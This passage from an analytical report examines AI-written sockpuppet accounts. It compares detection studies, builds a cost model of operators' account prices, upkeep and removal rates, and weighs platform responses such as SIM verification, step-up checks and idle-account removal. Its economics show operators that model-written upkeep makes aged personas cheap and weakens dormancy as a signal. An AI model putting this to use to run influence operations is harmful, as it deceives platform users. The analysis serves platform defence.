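The researchers compared AI-generated posts with manual posts in a set of 126. They bought the same amount of engagement for each post and measured how quickly it arrived. Engagement arrived sooner for AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and sooner for manual posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting manipulation, and suggest that the latter three platforms are better at countering automated AI-generated manipulation.

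The evidence for that is thin. The report doesn't give the number of posts of each kind, but an even split would be nine per platform. Delivery speed also depends on the sellers, who may have been busier or used different bots for some orders. A platform can also slow down fake likes without detecting whether a person or a model wrote the post.

A separate test of automatic registration gave clearer results, although it didn't involve writing. The team's software could open accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, though it met more obstacles on X and Instagram. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts it created, a check that aged accounts have already passed.

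### How far the results apply to real sockpuppets

Simulated bots may be easier to catch than real ones. One model often writes all their posts from similar instructions, so a detector can learn patterns in that model's writing instead of traits that sockpuppets share. In *TeleTwin*, a simple classifier distinguished simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, but it was trained on text from the same model. Such scores can fall a lot on a different botnet, as they did for Trokhymovych and colleagues' detectors.

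In other ways, the tests are harder than detecting real bots. Qiao and colleagues carefully disguised every bot, while the operators of fox8 and Digital Yard Signs published their models' error messages. Simulated bots also have no login records, devices or phone numbers, so the tests can't measure what a platform could do with that evidence.

These differences help explain why published results vary so much. In a review of research from 2019 to 2024, Xiong and colleagues cite detection accuracy above 98% in some controlled settings and, in others, evasion rates of up to 29.6% for bots enhanced with language models. To apply either figure to a platform, one would need to know which bots, humans and features the researchers used. A more informative test would train a detector on one botnet, then try it on a second botnet, built by a different team with a different model, and on human accounts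 from the same period.

None of these tests includes accounts labelled as dormant. BotSim's bots existed only for the simulation, and the NATO centre's accounts were new. The fake Telegram channels in the first *TeleTwin* experiment had two weeks of history. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that real operations often use aged accounts.

Trokhymovych and colleagues come closest to testing a change of owner. For each user, they kept the earlier discussions and had a model write replies for more recent ones. Together, the two parts resemble an account that a person used first and a language model later took over. But the detectors judged the new posts without comparing them with the old ones. The existing data would allow that comparison, although the model's replies were written to imitate the previous owner, which someone giving an account a new persona might not bother to do. To represent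 a reawakened account, the test would also need a long silence between the two parts, and some real users who had returned after a long silence.

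## What the prices and error rates imply for operators and platforms

Operators can buy replacements for removed accounts, but platforms punish real users when they remove the wrong ones. This report builds a simple model of the operator's costs to illustrate what removals achieve and where cheap writing changes the result. Most of the model's inputs come from published measurements, but nobody has checked it against data from a real operation.

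### What one day of use costs

Let A be the price of an account, W the number of days it waits before use, u the daily upkeep during that wait, c the daily cost of running it once it is in use, and r the daily rate at which the platform removes such accounts. Then:

cost per active day = r × (A + uW) + c

The sum in brackets is what the operator has spent by the time the account is put to use. If the removal rate r is constant, an account lasts 1 ÷ r days on average, so multiplying the sum by r spreads it over the account's working life and gives the replacement cost. The running cost, c, covers writing, staff time and expenses such as an internet connection.

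Language models lower c because they write the posts, and they lower u if the account posts while it waits. They don't lower A. Their effect on r is unclear, because fluent posts give a platform less reason to suspend an account, but an operator who uses a model to post more may attract attention.

In this example, A = $17, the median asking price for an X account in Beluri and colleagues' data, and u = 0, because the seller did the waiting. X removed 82% of the bulk accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tracked for 35 days, which gives r = −ln(1 − 0.82) ÷ 35 = 0.049. The average account then lasts about 20 days, and replacing accounts costs 0.049 × $17 = $0.83 a day.

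Running costs are harder to estimate. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll operations to estimate that a human-written post cost about $0.44 (range $0.06 to $1.91). A model's output cost about $0.01. The example assumes that c is $2 a day with human writers, which pays for four or five posts, and $0.02 a day with a model. The second figure is optimistic for 2023 but within Musser's range.

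| Account price | Running cost per day | Replacement cost per day | Total per day | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | $2.00 | $0.83 | $2.83 | 29% |
| $17 | $0.02 | $0.83 | $0.85 | 98% |
| $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.005 | $2.005 | 0.2% |
| $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.005 | $0.025 | 20% |

The last column also shows how much the platform can raise an operator's costs. If X doubled its removal rate, the operator of a $17 account would pay 29% more per day with human writers but 98% more with a model. Removal rates and account prices therefore affect an operator's costs more when writing is cheap.

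For a $0.10 account, roughly the price of a phone verification on X, running costs instead exceed replacement costs even when a model does the writing, and doubling the removal rate adds only half a cent a day. The two costs are equal when A = c ÷ r, which is $41 with human writers and $0.41 with a model. Failed purchases can push a cheap account above $0.41. At the 21% success rate that the Cambridge researchers had with one provider, a $0.10 verification costs $0.48 per working account.

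The table also gives operators a reason to avoid old accounts. Per day of use, the $17 account costs 41% more than the $0.10 one with human writers, but 34 times as much with a model. An aged account would have to last far longer or reach far more people to justify that difference. The formula includes days of use but doesn't include the number of readers.

### If someone still reads the posts

The running cost of two cents applies only if nobody checks what the model writes. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would have a person approve each post, and estimated that having a model write under this review could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. If the running cost c falls from $2 only to $0.60, replacement makes up 58% of the total for a $17 account. AI agents that run accounts unattended have since made the two-cent figure more plausible.

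Musser also points out that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing content. A includes some of that maintenance cost, but devices and connections belong in c, and a language model doesn't make them cheaper. If devices and connections add ten cents a day, replacement's share of the total cost falls from 98% to 87%.

### Why silence may stop saving money

Suppose an operator registers an account for $0.10 and keeps it for a year before using it. A human writer paid $0.44 per post would cost $161 for a year of daily posts, so leaving the account silent saves a lot of money. At a cent per post, it saves only $3.65. A year-old account with a full posting history would then cost less than $4, although it might have none of the followers that come with a $17 account.

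Dormancy may fade as a signal if u is close to zero, because operators would no longer need to choose between a cheap account with a gap in activity and an expensive one without.

Cheap upkeep removes one motive for dormancy, but operators may still keep accounts silent to avoid early detection, a risk the formula leaves out. An account that posts while it waits gives the platform something to detect, whereas Twitter suspended only 8% of the idle accounts in the 2013 study. If a platform removed personas that post while waiting at even a tenth of the rate for X's bulk bots, about one in six would last the year.

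### How much depends on the removal rate

The removal rate is the weakest input, because it comes from bulk bots. The traded YouTube channels that Cuevas and colleagues followed disappeared at a rate of only about 0.08% a day. At that rate, replacing a $17 account costs 1.4 cents a day, which is 41% of the total cost when a model writes the posts, compared with 98% at the bots' removal rate. A carefully run persona's removal rate could be closer to the channels' than to the bots'. The rate also varies by platform. In the same NATO test, VKontakte's was nearly 80 times TikTok's.

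The formula assumes a steady risk of removal, but platforms also remove accounts in sweeps. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes one sweep, aimed at automated replies. An operator may lose no accounts for months and then lose nearly all of them in a day. If that happens just before an election, it is worse for the operator than the same average loss spread evenly.

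Some operators stop using an account before the platform removes it. For short campaigns, the purchase price matters more than the removal rate. At the end of a one-week campaign, about 71% of the accounts would still be online, and the $17 accounts would have cost $2.87 per active day.

### A million accounts that wake up

The platform's main problem is that most people who return to an old account are probably harmless. Suppose a million dormant accounts become active and 1% of them are hostile. The 1% is assumed, because no platform has published the real share.

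Suppose the platform uses a detector with a recall of 88%, the average that Ariyarathne and colleagues report for state-backed campaigns. Their average precision of 89%, on test sets with equal numbers of hostile and ordinary accounts, implies a false positive rate near 11%. The detector would catch 8,800 of the 10,000 hostile accounts but also flag 108,900 of the 990,000 ordinary ones, so only about 7.5% of the accounts it flagged would be hostile.

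With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = bR ÷ [bR + (1 − b)F]

The table keeps recall at 88% and varies the other two.

| False positive rate | 1% of accounts hostile | 0.1% of accounts hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

A false positive rate of 0.1% makes the detector far more useful, but a platform usually achieves this by raising the threshold, which lowers recall. With the 47% recall that one of Tian and Rizoiu's models had at a 1% false positive rate, about 32% of the flags in this example would be correct, and the detector would miss 5,300 hostile accounts.

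The platform could have people check every flag. If a check takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $20 an hour, both assumed figures, then at 7.5% precision the platform spends about 67 minutes, or $22, for each hostile account it finds, more than the $17 the operator paid. At 90% precision it spends less than $2. Reviewers also make mistakes and can't settle every case.

When platforms remove accounts without review, users bear the harm of wrongful bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception, rejected the couple's appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

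Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the accounts in the reported cases. Those percentages don't show how many of Meta's bans are wrong. A tool can make fewer mistakes than a person and still ban many innocent users if it reviews enough accounts.

Constantin describes a case in which hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. A detector of repurposed accounts could be right that an account has changed hands, and the platform could still punish its rightful owner.

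### Why linked accounts change the odds

Evidence about a group can make a mediocre detector much more reliable. Suppose a platform finds sets of three accounts that share a device, each set is either entirely hostile or entirely innocent, and 1% of the sets are hostile. The detector flags all three members of 68% of the hostile sets (0.88³) but only 0.13% of the innocent ones (0.11³). About 84% of the sets with three flags would be hostile, compared with 7.5% of flagged accounts judged individually.

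This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. Three friends who return to an old fan forum for the same tournament may all change their behaviour in the same way, so a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag the others. If the mistakes always occur together, three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the share drops back to 7.5%.

The platform also has to find the links between accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested a detector based on shared retweets. Its precision was 99% on the fox8 botnet but averaged 43% across 32 state-backed campaigns, and its F1 was zero in nine of them. The detection company Cyabra found, in an analysis included in the NATO study, that newer fake accounts interact less with one another and more with popular real users. Group evidence would be less useful against these accounts.

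### Responses by the cost they raise

Platforms and AI companies can raise different terms in the cost formula, and each response misses some accounts.

| Response | Cost it raises | Accounts it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer verification | A, for new accounts | Accounts already registered |
| Monitoring by AI companies | c | Accounts whose operators run their own models |
| Limits on reawakened accounts | Total cost per day of full reach | Accounts that were never silent |
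| Step-up checks | c, or r if nobody responds | Personas with a person on hand |
| Removal of idle accounts | A, if fewer old accounts are available | Accounts whose operators log in |

The University of Cambridge researchers suggest that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. If every verification cost $4.93, as in Japan, instead of $0.10, using a new account with a model writing the posts would cost 26 cents a day instead of 2.5. But sellers can spread the cost of one SIM card over hundreds of platforms, and customers can buy numbers from countries where they are cheaper. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications but kept offering those from other countries.

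Stricter verification does nothing about accounts that are already registered, and may make them more valuable. It also burdens people who have no photo ID or who need to stay anonymous. The Cambridge price data can't show how many of them would give up on registering.

**Monitoring by AI companies.** When a company bans an operator for misusing its model, the operator has to spend time regaining access. Musser assumes this takes half an hour to two hours per ban, which costs $6.84 on average. If the company catches 1% of outputs, bans add about seven cents to the cost of each output. However, if the operator can switch to an open model that works 90% as well, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents per post, because beyond that point switching is cheaper. Monitoring can still expose a campaign, but it does little to raise the cost of writing.

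A platform could restrict an account's reach for 14 days after it resumes posting following a long dormancy. If the platform removed hostile accounts at the rate X removes bulk bots, about half of them would be gone before the limit ended. For an operator using a $17 account and a language model to write the posts, each day of full reach would cost $1.69 instead of $0.85.

The limit would also apply to the 990,000 innocent people in the earlier example. Some people return because something has happened, such as a flood in their town, and a two-week delay would defeat their purpose in returning. No platform appears to have published a test of such a limit, so its effect on real users is unknown. Language models make it cheap for operators to keep their accounts active, and if operators respond that way, the limit would mainly burden innocent users.

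Instead of removing a suspicious account, a platform can use a step-up check, which asks for more proof that the user is human. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X now asks flagged accounts for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X as saying that "unusual or automated-looking activity" can trigger the check.

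Good data on the burden for real users come from an older system at Google. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users, such as requests to enter a texted code. In 52% of cases the user failed to sign in at first, but 97% got into their account within a short period, about the same as with passwords alone (96%). Many of the failures came from users giving up or asking for a different challenge. Among users on a familiar device or network who entered a texted code, 98% got it right.

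If the same rates applied to the 108,900 innocent accounts flagged earlier, about 57,000 users would fail at first and about 3,000 would still be locked out after a short period. This would do much less harm than removing all 108,900 accounts. But people who return after years may do worse, because they have had longer to forget answers and change phone numbers. Doerfler and colleagues found that users trying to recover an account answered their security question correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 78% for users logging in from a familiar device or network.

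In the same study, automated bots failed every challenge that involved a texted code or a registered device, but those bots were using stolen passwords to break into other people's accounts. The operator of a sockpuppet may control the phone number on file. A face check can show that someone is present, but not that the person is, say, a nurse in Ohio. By Musser's wage figures, a minute of an employee's time costs between 2 and 16 cents. Frequent checks would add noticeably to a running cost of two cents a day, but one check would barely affect someone who paid $17 for the account.

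**Removal of idle accounts.** Platforms usually define activity as logging in, so operators can avoid removal without posting, even though it seems the most direct answer to dormant accounts. X's *Inactive account policy* tells users to log in at least every 30 days and says that "prolonged inactivity" may lead to permanent removal. When Twitter warned accounts idle for more than six months in 2019, their owners only had to log in and didn't have to tweet (Entrepreneur, 2019). An operator can log in for almost nothing, so u stays close to zero.

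The policy works better against hijackers, because no one logs in to a forgotten account. *Updating our inactive account policies* (Kricheli, 2023) announced that Google may delete personal accounts after two years without use, following several warnings. Google found that abandoned accounts were at least ten times less likely than active ones to have two-step verification. Deleting them leaves thieves fewer old accounts to take over, which could raise A for everyone who buys such accounts. Google said it had no plans to delete accounts with YouTube videos, so the rule doesn't cover the channels that people trade.

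X's policy on inactive accounts has evidently left many old ones in place. Some accounts in Alethea's 2024 investigation had posted nothing for about ten years, so either someone kept logging in or the company didn't enforce the policy. Gulf News reported in 2023 that Elon Musk had announced the removal of accounts inactive for several years.

Stricter enforcement would also delete posts that people value. SlashGear's *10 Major Brands That Will Delete Your Account For Inactivity* raises the concern of losing tweets by users who have died, and Musk responded that accounts could be archived. An archive that keeps old posts but blocks new ones would stop operators from using the account. It would still lock out the cyclist who comes back after ten years, unless the platform lets users reopen archived accounts, which would require its own step-up check.
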